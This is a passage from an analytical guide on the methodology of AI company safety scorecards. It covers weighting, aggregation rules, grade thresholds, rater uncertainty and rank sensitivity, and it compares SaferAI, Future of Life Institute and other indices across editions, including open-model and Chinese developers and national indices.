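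People who average levels can fairly reply that real scales are rarely so uneven. D loses its lead only if the step from 4 to 5 is worth more than the two steps from 2 to 4 combined. For example, on the earlier scale for independent testing, few reviewers would value the freedom to publish added at level 5 more than everything added between levels 2 and 4. Averaging also works well when firms that do better on one indicator usually do better on the rest, because most relabellings then leave the ranking unchanged.

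An author can check before publishing whether the order of two firms' average scores depends on the numbers assigned to the ratings. If all indicators have equal weight and use the same numbers, the author can sort each firm's ratings from highest to lowest and compare the lists place by place. A firm rated 5, 4 and 2 has a higher average than one rated 4, 4 and 1 under any numbers that increase with the rating, because its first and third ratings are higher and its second is equal. If each firm has the higher rating in at least one place, as with 5, 2 and 4, 4, some choice of numbers will reverse the order. The author should then work out how uneven the steps between ratings would have to be to reverse it, and ask the raters whether that is plausible.

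Some published scales have uneven steps. SaferAI's marks are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. On three equally weighted criteria, a company with 75%, 0% and 0% averages 25.0%, which is higher than the 23.3% average of a company with 50%, 10% and 10%. If SaferAI had numbered the same seven steps from 0 to 6, the second company would score higher, with 1.67 against 1.33. On the Future of Life Institute's scale, rising from an F to a D− adds 0.7 points, but rising from a D− to a D adds only 0.3. The spacing on both scales may be reasonable, but it isn't based on a measurement.

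An author who doesn't want to assume how far apart the ratings are can use only their order. In one method the OECD describes, the author compares firms in pairs and counts the indicators on which each is ahead, so a large lead counts no more than a small one. On SaferAI's four dimensions, Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI on two and behind on two, so they tie. The comparisons can also form a cycle, with one firm ahead of a second, the second ahead of a third, and the third ahead of the first. The OECD cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem as proof that no way of combining rankings is perfect.

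### Choosing weights

Most composite indicators give every part the same weight. The OECD points out that equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and that any weights are essentially value judgements. SaferAI gives each of its four dimensions a quarter of the total, while Stelling and colleagues weighted the criteria within each dimension by how much they thought each mattered to risk management. The Future of Life Institute gives its six domain scores equal weight in the overall score.

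Weighting groups equally usually gives the items inside them unequal weights. The institute's information sharing domain has ten indicators and its existential safety domain has four, yet each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score. An indicator therefore counts for 1.7% on average in information sharing and 4.2% in existential safety. If the institute weighted each domain by its number of indicators, OpenAI's summer 2026 score would rise by roughly 0.1, judging by its domain grades, and its C would become a C+. The institute's method is still better, because weighting by number of indicators would have made the current harms domain count for more in that edition simply because the institute added two indicators to it.

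The weights in an average determine how much of a gain in one indicator makes up for a loss in another, and the OECD warns against treating them as measures of importance. Under SaferAI's equal weights, a company that loses 10 points in risk treatment can make up for it by gaining 10 in governance. If governance had twice the weight of risk treatment, a gain of 5 would be enough. It would therefore be better to ask experts how much security they would give up for one more level of whistleblower protection, because asking how important that protection is will not produce the right weights. If they answer "none", no set of weights can express their view.

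One common way to set weights is to give each expert 100 points to divide among the indicators, then average the results. The OECD thinks this works for at most 10 to 12 indicators, so a panel could use it for SaferAI's four dimensions but not for all 65 criteria at once. Experts may also give most of their points to whatever they think needs urgent attention, and those weights would go out of date as companies improved.

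Statistical methods take the weights from the data instead. Principal components analysis, for example, gives the most weight to indicators that rise and fall together. The OECD advises against it when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators, which is clearly the case with twelve companies and 65 criteria. With enough data, the method would still give little weight to a safeguard whose ratings didn't rise and fall with the others, even if that safeguard mattered most.

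Overlapping indicators get extra weight even if nobody chose to give it to them. A high correlation between two indicators suggests overlap but doesn't prove that they measure the same thing. In an index of electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, and the OECD leaves open whether they should count as one indicator or two. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* explains that SaferAI left governance out of its first ratings because of the same concern about overlap.

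The later decision to include governance puts Anthropic first. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33% with all four dimensions, but OpenAI would lead by 33% to 29% without governance. If the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally, Anthropic leads only if governance has more than about 19% of the total weight.

### Letting strengths offset weaknesses

In an ordinary average, a high rating in one area makes up for a low one elsewhere. The example below combines the ratings of two invented firms in three ways.

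| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 5 | 4 |
| Monitoring for misuse | 5 | 4 |
| Incident response | 5 | 3 |
| Security of model weights | 1 | 4 |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| Geometric mean | 3.34 | 3.72 |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 |

The arithmetic mean is the usual average. For the geometric mean, multiply the four ratings and take the fourth root:

A: (5 × 5 × 5 × 1)<sup>1/4</sup> = 125<sup>1/4</sup> = 3.34

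B: (4 × 4 × 3 × 4)<sup>1/4</sup> = 192<sup>1/4</sup> = 3.72

A low rating pulls the geometric mean down more than a high one pulls it up, so A's three 5s no longer compensate for its poor security. A also has more reason to fix its worst problem, because raising security from 1 to 2 adds 0.63 to the geometric mean but only 0.25 to the arithmetic mean, where a one-level increase in any rating adds the same amount.

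The method of combining scores also changes the order at the top of SaferAI's table. Anthropic's dimension scores are 26, 21, 41 and 49%, and OpenAI's are 32, 28, 38 and 35%. Anthropic has the higher arithmetic mean, but OpenAI's scores are more even, so it has the higher geometric mean (33.0 to 32.4) and the higher minimum (28 to 21).

The geometric mean depends on ratios, so it treats a 4 as twice as good as a 2, which a five-point ordinal scale can't support. It also depends on where the numbering starts. If the levels ran from 0 to 4, firm A would have 4, 4, 4 and 0, and its geometric mean would be 0. The minimum uses only the order of the levels, but it assumes that a given level is equally demanding for every indicator.

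#### When one failure undoes the rest

An arithmetic mean also assumes that the value of one indicator doesn't depend on the others. The OECD gives the example of air pollutants that together did far more damage to plants than the sum of their separate effects. AI safeguards can depend on each other too. Monitoring does little good if a thief can copy the model's weights and run the model on other computers, so firm A's 5 for monitoring relies on a safeguard that A lacks. In such cases a minimum rule, which gives a firm the level of its weakest safeguard, describes the danger better than any average. It also stops a firm from raising its score through easy improvements while leaving the hardest problem alone.

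The levels of the Capability Maturity Model worked roughly this way. But a minimum rule discards a lot of information, because a firm rated 5, 5, 5 and 1 gets the same score as one rated 1 on everything. If the Future of Life Institute had used each company's lowest domain grade as its overall grade in summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI would have received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. Each of these is the company's grade for existential safety, so the other five domains would have had no effect.

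Errors also do more harm under a minimum rule, because one mistaken low rating can lower the whole score. Suppose a company deserves a 3 on each of six safeguards, and raters independently score each one too low 10% of the time. The chance that at least one is scored too low is 1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 47%. With 20 safeguards, it is 88%. A longer list of indicators would therefore make companies look worse even if they hadn't changed. Scoring an undisclosed practice as 1 would also lower the whole score.

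Safeguards can also back each other up. If a filter misses a dangerous request, monitoring may still catch it, and the weakest safeguard's score is then a poor measure of the whole system. For some criteria, Stelling and colleagues take the higher of two marks, rather than the lower, when a company can reach the same goal in two ways. For example, a company with weak internal evaluations can get full marks if it commissions robust ones from outsiders. This rule is sensible when either approach can truly substitute for the other.

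A scorecard could therefore average most of its indicators and cap the result based on a few critical safeguards chosen in advance. For example, the cap could be one level above the score of the weakest critical safeguard. If all four safeguards in the table were critical, firm A's score would fall from 4.00 to 2, while firm B's would stay at 3.75. The scorecard's author would have to justify the choice of critical safeguards, since leaving out security would keep A's score at 4.00.

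### Cutting scores into grades

Many scorecards turn the combined score back into a grade, so a small change in the score can change the grade. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a C+ in winter 2025 and a C in summer 2026, although the company's score fell by only 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28.

The summer report gives OpenAI an overall grade of C in its tables but a C+ in its discussion of the rankings. The C+ is probably a slip. Rounding OpenAI's 2.28 to the nearest grade would produce a C+, but the same rule would turn Anthropic's 2.66 into a B−, and the text gives Anthropic a C+. All the overall grades in the tables of both editions fit a rule of rounding down.

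That rule has a large effect on the summer results.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Six of the nine companies would get a better grade under the other rule, and one would fail instead of three. Neither rule is wrong, but rounding down suits a safety scorecard because a company must reach a standard to get the grade. However, a headline about three failing companies partly reflects the choice of rule as well as the companies' conduct.

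An overall grade can also hide large changes in the domain grades. OpenAI's overall score barely moved between the two editions, and its overall grade lost only a plus sign, but five of its six domain grades changed. It fell from B to C+ in risk assessment, from C+ to C in governance and from B to B− in information sharing, and rose from C− to C in current harms and from D to D+ in existential safety. These changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score, so the domain grades show much more about what happened at OpenAI than the overall grade does.

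The institute publishes the score next to the grade, which helps readers see when a company narrowly missed a higher grade. An author could also keep a company's previous grade unless its score had changed by more than the margin of error.

### How precise is a panel's score?

A different group of equally qualified experts would probably not have given OpenAI a score of exactly 2.28. The standard error estimates how much the average score would typically vary between such groups. It is the standard deviation of the raters' scores (a measure of their spread) divided by the square root of the number of raters.

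The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the real figure. As an illustration, suppose that seven raters each gave OpenAI an overall score and that the standard deviation was 0.7, or about two grade steps:

standard error = 0.7 ÷ √7 ≈ 0.26

OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, which is less than a tenth of the standard error. A 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.65 either side of its score of 2.28, from 1.63 to 2.93, or from a D+ to a B−. That is 2.45 times the standard error, rather than the familiar 1.96, because there were only seven raters.

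Comparisons between companies graded by the same people are often more precise than single scores, because differences in strictness cancel out. This partly applies to changes over time too, since six reviewers served on both the eight-member winter panel and the seven-member summer panel. With two separate panels and the same spread, the standard error of the change would be about 0.36. Even if the overlap cut this to 0.12, a change of 0.03 would be much smaller than the standard error.

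The real error could be larger or smaller than in this example. Not every reviewer grades every domain, so each domain score is based on fewer opinions, but independent errors in different domains would partly cancel when the institute averages them. A standard error also measures only disagreement between raters, not mistakes they all share or the effects of the author's choices about weights and averages.

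### Testing the choices

To find out how much those choices matter, an author can calculate the scores again with different ones. The OECD distinguishes two parts of this work. Uncertainty analysis shows how far the scores or ranks vary when the inputs and methods change, and sensitivity analysis shows which of the changes is responsible for most of the variation. A simple version goes like this:

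1. List the choices that a reasonable person might have made differently, such as the weights, the type of average, the spacing of levels and the treatment of missing evidence.
2. Calculate every company's score under each alternative.
3. Record the best and worst rank that each company gets, which is its rank interval.
4. Find out which choices moved the companies furthest.

The OECD tried five sets of weights on 23 countries from a United Nations index of technology. Finland came first every time, but Norway placed anywhere from 5th to 16th, so its position depended mainly on the weights.

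The next table applies the same idea to SaferAI's scores, using seven methods: the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, the minimum, and the arithmetic mean with each of the four dimensions left out in turn. Tied companies share the better rank. The calculation uses the rounded percentages that Stelling and colleagues published, so unrounded figures could change the ranks of companies with very close results.

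| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Rank by average | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 1 | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 2 | 1–2 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 3 | 3–5 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 4 | 3–6 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 5 | 3–6 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 6 | 4–9 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 7 | 6–7 |
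| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 8 | 5–11 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 9 | 6–9 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8–11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 11 | 9–12 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 12 | 11–12 |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places under every method, so SaferAI can be confident that their frameworks score best by its criteria, but less confident about which of the two is better. Meta and Google DeepMind have identical intervals, so the one-percentage-point difference between their scores means little.

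xAI has the widest interval. It comes 5th if risk treatment doesn't count and joint 11th under the minimum rule, because it scored only 5% for treatment and between 16% and 22% for everything else. Amazon has a similar average but more even scores, and it is always 6th or 7th. A single rank tells readers roughly where Amazon stands, but for xAI they need to see the separate dimensions.

In SaferAI's data, changing from the arithmetic to the geometric mean moves no company by more than one place in the ranking, while scoring each company by its lowest rating moves three of them by three places. The type of mean therefore matters little for these data, and an author should spend more effort deciding whether any weakness is serious enough to limit the whole score.

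These rank intervals are not confidence intervals, because nobody has assigned a probability to each method. Leaving out a quarter of the evidence is a severe test, and many readers would reject some of the seven methods. The intervals are also calculated as if SaferAI's marks were correct. A fuller analysis would also vary the marks according to how much raters disagree, and draw thousands of random sets of weights from a range that experts consider reasonable.

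## Comparing companies across scorecards and years

In autumn 2023, OpenAI scored 74% in a review of AI companies' safety policies. SaferAI gave it 33% in December 2025, and the Future of Life Institute gave it a C in July 2026. The three groups of reviewers read different documents and applied different standards, so the results don't show whether OpenAI got better or worse.

### Scope, evidence and standard

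Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues wrote the 2023 review, which appears on the website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge. Just before the UK's AI Safety Summit, the British government published 42 recommended practices for AI developers, and six companies released their safety policies at its request. A team of 15 researchers gave each company 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it "maybe" met and 0 for each it did not meet, so a company that "maybe" met every practice would have scored 50%.

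OpenAI lost points mainly because it had not yet published its policy for scaling up its models responsibly. SaferAI now rates only policies of this kind, so OpenAI's 33% is based on a document published after it earned its 74%.

SaferAI's standard is also much higher. The British list included "conduct research to advance AI safety", which all six companies met, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the wording was too vague. SaferAI took its 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Stelling and colleagues call them an aspirational benchmark. They calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion. That is 20 points below OpenAI's score in 2023.

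The Future of Life Institute's C covers far more than either percentage, because safety frameworks are only one of its six domains. The 2023 review also used letter grades, and OpenAI's 74% was coincidentally also a C. Under the 2023 rules, anything below 50% was an F, so all twelve companies on SaferAI's scorecard would have failed.

Scope also explains much of the disagreement about Meta and Google DeepMind. They score almost the same on SaferAI's scorecard (21% and 20%), but on AI Lab Watch Meta scores 5% and DeepMind 20%. On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman gave DeepMind 26% for planning for the early arrival of dangerous capabilities and 13% for sharing information about risks, and gave Meta 0% for both. SaferAI rates only the companies' frameworks, and Meta's does well because it is specific. It describes concrete routes to disaster, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-defended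 corporate network, and its 41% for modelling risks is the highest of the twelve companies.

Different raters do not fully explain such gaps. Stein-Perlman and eight others wrote the 2023 review, in which Meta got 48%, and he later gave Meta 5% on his own scorecard.

### Converting scores to a common scale

A journalist or an investor might want to put all these results on a scale from 1 to 5. The simplest way is to divide each company's score by the maximum possible score, multiply by 4 and add 1.

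| Company | 2023 review | SaferAI, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% = 4.3 | 34% = 2.4 | 2.66 out of 4.3 = 3.5 |
| OpenAI | 74% = 4.0 | 33% = 2.3 | 2.28 out of 4.3 = 3.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% = 4.0 | 20% = 1.8 | 2.01 out of 4.3 = 2.9 |
| Meta | 48% = 2.9 | 21% = 1.8 | 1.32 out of 4.3 = 2.2 |

OpenAI's scores are now 4.0, 2.3 and 3.1. They still aren't comparable, because they measure different things by different standards. A formula can convert Fahrenheit to Celsius because both scales measure temperature, but no formula can convert a score for a written framework into a score for a company's whole safety effort.

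An analyst could adjust the scorecards to have the same average and spread. This would correct for SaferAI's general strictness, but only if the companies on each scorecard were equally good on average. There is little reason to assume they are, since SaferAI's twelve include Cohere and Naver, while the Future of Life Institute's nine include DeepSeek and Mistral. The adjustment also wouldn't settle whether Meta or Google DeepMind is ahead, because any conversion that keeps the order within each scorecard will leave Meta ahead of Google DeepMind on SaferAI's and behind it on AI Lab Watch's.

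### How researchers split up the disagreement between sustainability ratings

Investors have had a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave to the same 924 firms. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. By contrast, credit ratings from the two largest agencies have a correlation above 0.9.

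Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts:

- scope, when one agency rates a subject that another leaves out, such as lobbying
- measurement, when two agencies rate the same subject with different indicators, such as judging labour practices by staff turnover or by the number of lawsuits from workers
- weights, when they disagree about how much each subject should count

To separate these, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and calculated each agency's score for each firm in every category it covered. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's overall ratings. This let them calculate how much of the gap between two agencies' ratings would remain if both covered the same categories or weighted them the same way.

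Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement between agencies, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%. Agreeing on weights would therefore do little to bring their ratings closer. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that rated a firm highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others, which looks like the halo effect in panels of human raters.

A simplified version of the method works for a single company on two scorecards. Suppose scorecard P gives a company a 4 for its safety framework, weighted 60%, and a 3 for testing, weighted 40%. Scorecard Q gives it a 2 for its framework and a 3 for testing, each weighted 30%, and a 1 for safety research, weighted 40%.

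| | P | Q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Without research, which only Q rates | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Without research, and with equal weights | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Leaving out research closes 0.6 of the gap, so that part comes from a difference in scope. Using equal weights closes another 0.1. The remaining 1.0 comes from measurement, because P's raters gave the framework a 4 and Q's raters gave it a 2. Taking the steps in a different order can change the split slightly.

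### The same analysis for AI safety scorecards

Nobody could currently repeat the full ESG study for AI safety. SaferAI publishes its mark for every criterion, but the Future of Life Institute publishes reviewers' grades only for whole domains. The two scorecards also share only five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

For those five companies, SaferAI's December 2025 scores and the institute's scores from the same winter have a correlation of 0.83. This is higher than the ESG average, but with only five companies the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.99. Most of the agreement comes from both publishers ranking Anthropic and OpenAI as the top two. SaferAI ranks the other three in the order Meta, DeepMind, xAI, while the institute ranks them DeepMind, xAI, Meta.

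We can still roughly test the effect of scope, because the Future of Life Institute's index grades safety frameworks on SaferAI's four areas of risk management. If scope caused the institute and SaferAI to disagree about Meta and DeepMind, they should disagree less when we compare frameworks alone. They didn't in winter 2025, when the institute's index put DeepMind ahead of Meta by 0.98 points overall and by a whole letter, C+ to D+, on frameworks. SaferAI's focus on explicit commitments explains its gap with AI Lab Watch well, but the institute's reviewers preferred DeepMind even on frameworks.

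Different weights might explain part of that preference. DeepMind would overtake Meta on SaferAI's own marks if risk treatment counted for more than about 32% of the total and the other three areas shared the rest equally. But weights can't easily explain why the reviewers gave DeepMind the same C+ as Anthropic, which is 14 points ahead on SaferAI's scorecard. SaferAI marks Anthropic higher than DeepMind in three areas and equal in risk analysis, so DeepMind could tie only if risk analysis got all the weight. A C+ covers a range of scores, so the shared grade may hide a small lead. Even so, the reviewers probably judged the same kind of text differently from SaferAI, perhaps because SaferAI marks down hedged wording more heavily.

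Measurement therefore seems to matter a lot here too, but a few comparisons can't show whether its share is close to 56%. If the institute published average grades for each indicator, outsiders could check.

### When the method changes between editions

Comparing a company's scores across years has similar problems, because publishers often revise their methods. SaferAI gave Anthropic 2.2 out of 5 (44%) in October 2024 but 35% in July 2025, and lowered its label from "moderate" to "weak". Google DeepMind's score also fell, and OpenAI overtook it for second place.

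Between those two editions, SaferAI switched to rating frameworks alone, added governance and replaced its scale. Rating only frameworks probably hurt DeepMind, which publishes a lot of safety research but makes few firm commitments. Adding governance probably helped Anthropic, since governance is its best area. The fall in a company's score reflects these changes in method as well as any real change in its conduct, and readers can't separate the effects using the published numbers.

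Comparisons within the newer method are safer, but small changes can still mislead. Between July and December 2025, with 65 criteria both times, Anthropic's score fell from 35% to 34%, Meta's from 22% to 21% and xAI's from 18% to 16%. In December, SaferAI rated the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which is probably the same text it had rated in July. If so, Anthropic lost its point because the raters rechecked their marks, and a one-point change is too small to mean much.

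The December percentages may also no longer be SaferAI's latest. The Future of Life Institute says SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, and the December edition doesn't cover the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026. Anyone quoting SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic should give the edition and the version of the policy it rates.

The institute keeps its method more stable, but its indicators, panel and list of companies all changed between winter 2025 and summer 2026. It added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use. Meta's grade in that domain fell from D+ to D−, and reviewers mentioned a $375 million jury finding against the company over children's safety. Because reviewers grade the whole domain at once, readers can't remove the new indicators and recalculate the grade.

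Adding a company changes the average even if no other company's score changes. The eight companies in the winter edition averaged 1.56. By summer, the average for all companies was 1.27, a fall of 0.28 when calculated from unrounded averages. A lower average among the original eight accounts for 0.16 of the fall, and the addition of Mistral, which scored 0.33, accounts for the other 0.12.

Ranks and scores can move in opposite directions. Alibaba Cloud's score fell from 0.98 to 0.87, but it rose from eighth place to sixth because xAI and DeepSeek fell further. A press release that mentioned only the rise in rank would be accurate but misleading.

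### Do scores register a weakened promise?

A good test of a scorecard is whether its scores change when a company withdraws an important commitment. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

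The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more broadly that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement, though this erosion is much less clear from the grades.

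| Company | Safety frameworks, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 | Overall score, winter | Overall score, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | C− | 1.10 | 1.32 |

Reviewers criticised four companies for loosening their pledges, but only one of them got a worse grade for its framework. Two got a better grade and one got the same grade. Anthropic's overall score fell by 0.01, although four of its six domain grades rose and the other two fell. A reader who followed only the overall grades would not learn that the industry's leading companies had retreated from a central promise.

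Anthropic's higher grade can reasonably be defended. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards and added reports on overall risk. The institute's reviewers credited the policy for its detailed thresholds and for outside reviews of those reports. They may have thought these improvements outweighed the lost promise.

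Anthropic argues that some commitments only make sense if other companies match them, since a company that paused alone would fall behind. Critics reply that such conditions let the whole industry lower its standards together. An average grade can't represent both views, because people who accept Anthropic's argument will think the policy has become more realistic, while those who agree with the critics will think it has lost its most important part.

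Such changes are also hard to detect because a single criterion has little effect on the overall score. One of SaferAI's 65 criteria covers a commitment to halt development, and SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% on it under the old policy. If that criterion carried a tenth of the weight within its dimension, which counts for a quarter of the overall score, cutting the mark to 0% would lower the overall score by 0.1 × 0.25 × 50 = 1.25 points. Anthropic would drop from 34% to about 33%, a change no bigger than the one that probably came from rechecking.

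The same mark can also cover very different promises. SaferAI's highest mark for this criterion was 50%, which it apparently gave to both OpenAI, which committed to "halt further development" at critical thresholds, and xAI, which wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". METR's yes-or-no count of policies that set conditions for halting development is even less sensitive to such differences. It includes all four companies that loosened their pledges, and a developer could add an exception for competitive pressure and still be counted.

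Comparing two versions of a policy line by line works much better. Stelling and colleagues did this for Google DeepMind and xAI, which both revised their frameworks during the assessment. DeepMind's earlier version named three internal councils that would oversee its decisions, while the new one refers to an "appropriate governance function". DeepMind also removed a figure from the earlier version, which gave doubling the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. xAI had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but later wrote that it "may notify" them.

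These changes lowered several of DeepMind's individual marks, but its overall score stayed at 20%, probably because it gained marks elsewhere, for example by adding harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. A scorecard should therefore list separately the commitments each company has added, strengthened, weakened or removed since the last edition, along with the company's reasons. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained its change at length, while other companies revised their frameworks without clear justification. An explanation lets outsiders judge whether the change was sensible, though it doesn't restore the commitment.

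### Scoring old evidence again

When a publisher changes its method, it can find out how much of a change in score is real by applying the new method to the old evidence. For example, if a company scored 44 in the first year and 35 in the second under the new method, the publisher could rescore the first year's evidence with the new method and compare the result with 35.

| | First year's evidence | Second year's evidence |
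|---|---|---|
| Old method | 44 | 47 |
| New method | 33 | 35 |

The publisher released only the 44 and the 35, so the company appears to have got worse by 9 points. Scoring the first year's evidence by the new method gives 33:

published change = change of method + change in the company

35 − 44 = (33 − 44) + (35 − 33) = −11 + 2

The company improved by 2 points under the new method, but the change of method lowered its score by 11. Scoring the second year's evidence by the old method gives an improvement of 3 points, so both methods show that the company got better. If the methods had given opposite results, the publisher would need to say which of the things it measures had improved and which had declined.

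Rescoring earlier years with current criteria is easiest for a publisher that rates documents. SaferAI could apply its current criteria to any old framework it has kept, and Anthropic's policy lists five versions since September 2023. The same people should score the old and new versions, in mixed order and preferably without dates, so that they don't expect to find progress. They should also ignore anything they learned later, such as whether the company kept a promise.

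Regrading by a panel takes more work, because its members would have to reread the old evidence. The Future of Life Institute keeps its evidence in grading sheets, so it could ask the current reviewers to grade the winter sheets for two or three companies. The difference between the old and new grades would show how much the change of panel matters. As an easier check, the institute could compare the average grades from only the six reviewers who took part both times.

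New indicators are harder to score for past years because the old sheets contain no evidence on military use. Staff could search for news reports from that period, but they would miss anything that companies have since deleted. If the search finds too little, the publisher should start a new series for that domain instead of treating the old and new grades as comparable.

### Developers of open models

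Comparisons can also be unfair to companies that work differently from the ones a publisher had in mind. Mistral, which makes open models that anyone can download and modify, came last in the summer 2026 index, its first appearance there. The company told the news agency AFP that the institute's framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that he was very disappointed by the result and that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about its survey.

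Tegmark's reply is partly fair, but it doesn't answer the objection. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can restrict fine-tuning, but Mistral can't supervise what people do with a copy they have downloaded.

The British guidance behind the 2023 review recognised this problem, noting that developers who release open models can't use many methods of preventing misuse because they can't monitor use or withdraw a faulty version. Meta, which then released its main models openly, lost most of its points in that review on protecting model weights and preventing misuse.

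Whether those low marks are fair depends on what the score measures. If it measures how diligently a company carries out the practices available to it, a practice that is impossible for open models should count as "not applicable". If it measures the risk that remains, the missing safeguard should count in full, because criminals can use a downloaded model without being monitored. A scorecard that counts only the lost controls also misses the benefits of open release, such as letting independent researchers examine the model.

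The objection explains little of Mistral's result, however. Even if reviewers had raised its grade for current harms from an F to a C, its overall score would be at most 0.67, still short of the 0.7 needed for a D−. Mistral also got an F for its safety framework because it hasn't published one, and a company that makes open models can still write down how it decides whether to release them. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai release open models too, and both got a C− for current harms.

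Better indicators for open models would cover what the company can control before release. Raters could check whether the company tests a model with its safeguards removed, whether it first releases the model to a few trusted users, and which test results would lead it to keep the weights private.

### Developers in China

Many of Chinese companies' safety duties come from the state, so the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets include a section on Chinese regulation, kept from the previous edition. The section covers national laws, local rules, technical standards, drafts and policy guidance, and relates them to the domains that reviewers grade. The institute wants to stop reviewers from marking a company down only because it doesn't publish the kinds of voluntary policies common in the United States and Europe.

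The section helps reviewers understand the evidence but doesn't specify how much credit to give companies for obeying the law. The institute's report says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". On existential safety, it describes relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity". This criticism is reasonable if the score measures a company's own initiative. But if it measures how well the risks are controlled, a legally required test protects the public as much as a voluntary one.

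Reviewers should also apply the same rule to Western companies. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Those companies got credit for the frameworks. The fairest approach is to score a practice the same way whether or not the law requires it, and to record the legal requirement separately. Reviewers still need evidence that the company carries out the practice, since a legal requirement doesn't prove compliance.

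Some indicators favour Western companies more directly. The information sharing domain covers whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice, reported to the G7 and joined the commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. A company that sells mainly in China has less reason to sign the EU code or report to the G7, whatever its safety practices. Signing can still be useful evidence, but a scorecard could give equal credit for comparable promises to a Chinese regulator.

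SaferAI avoids most of these problems by rating only companies that kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework. But Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) made the same promise and did not publish one, so they have no score, while Cohere published a framework and came last with 8%. Listing the companies that broke the promise in the same table, marked "no framework published", would stop readers from assuming that Cohere did worse than they did.

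## Comparing countries

Several indices score governments, which make many of the rules that AI developers follow. Researchers base most national scores on information available from outside the country, such as laws, institutes, research papers and signatures on international declarations. This information is good evidence of what a government has set up, but weaker evidence of how well its efforts work.

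### The Global Index for AI Safety

The *Global Index for AI Safety* rates its 40 countries on six pillars.

| Pillar | What raises the score | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Strong cybersecurity, few reported AI incidents | International Telecommunication Union; OECD incident monitor |
| Institutions | A national AI safety institute, network or laboratory | Public information |
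| Instruments | Laws and technical or policy frameworks on AI safety | Public information |
| Research | Papers and patents on AI safety | A computer science bibliography; patent records |
| International participation | Taking part in any of ten declarations, meetings and commitments | Lists of participants |
| Preparation for existential risk | A government plan (60%) and the grades of the country's companies (40%) | The Future of Life Institute's 2024 grades, for the companies |

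Existential risks are those that could destroy humanity or permanently end its control over its future. The index found no government with a plan for them, so every country scored zero on the 60% of the score that depends on its government. Any points came from the grades of companies the country hosts, such as Google DeepMind's D for the UK. The 37 countries that host no graded company scored zero overall.

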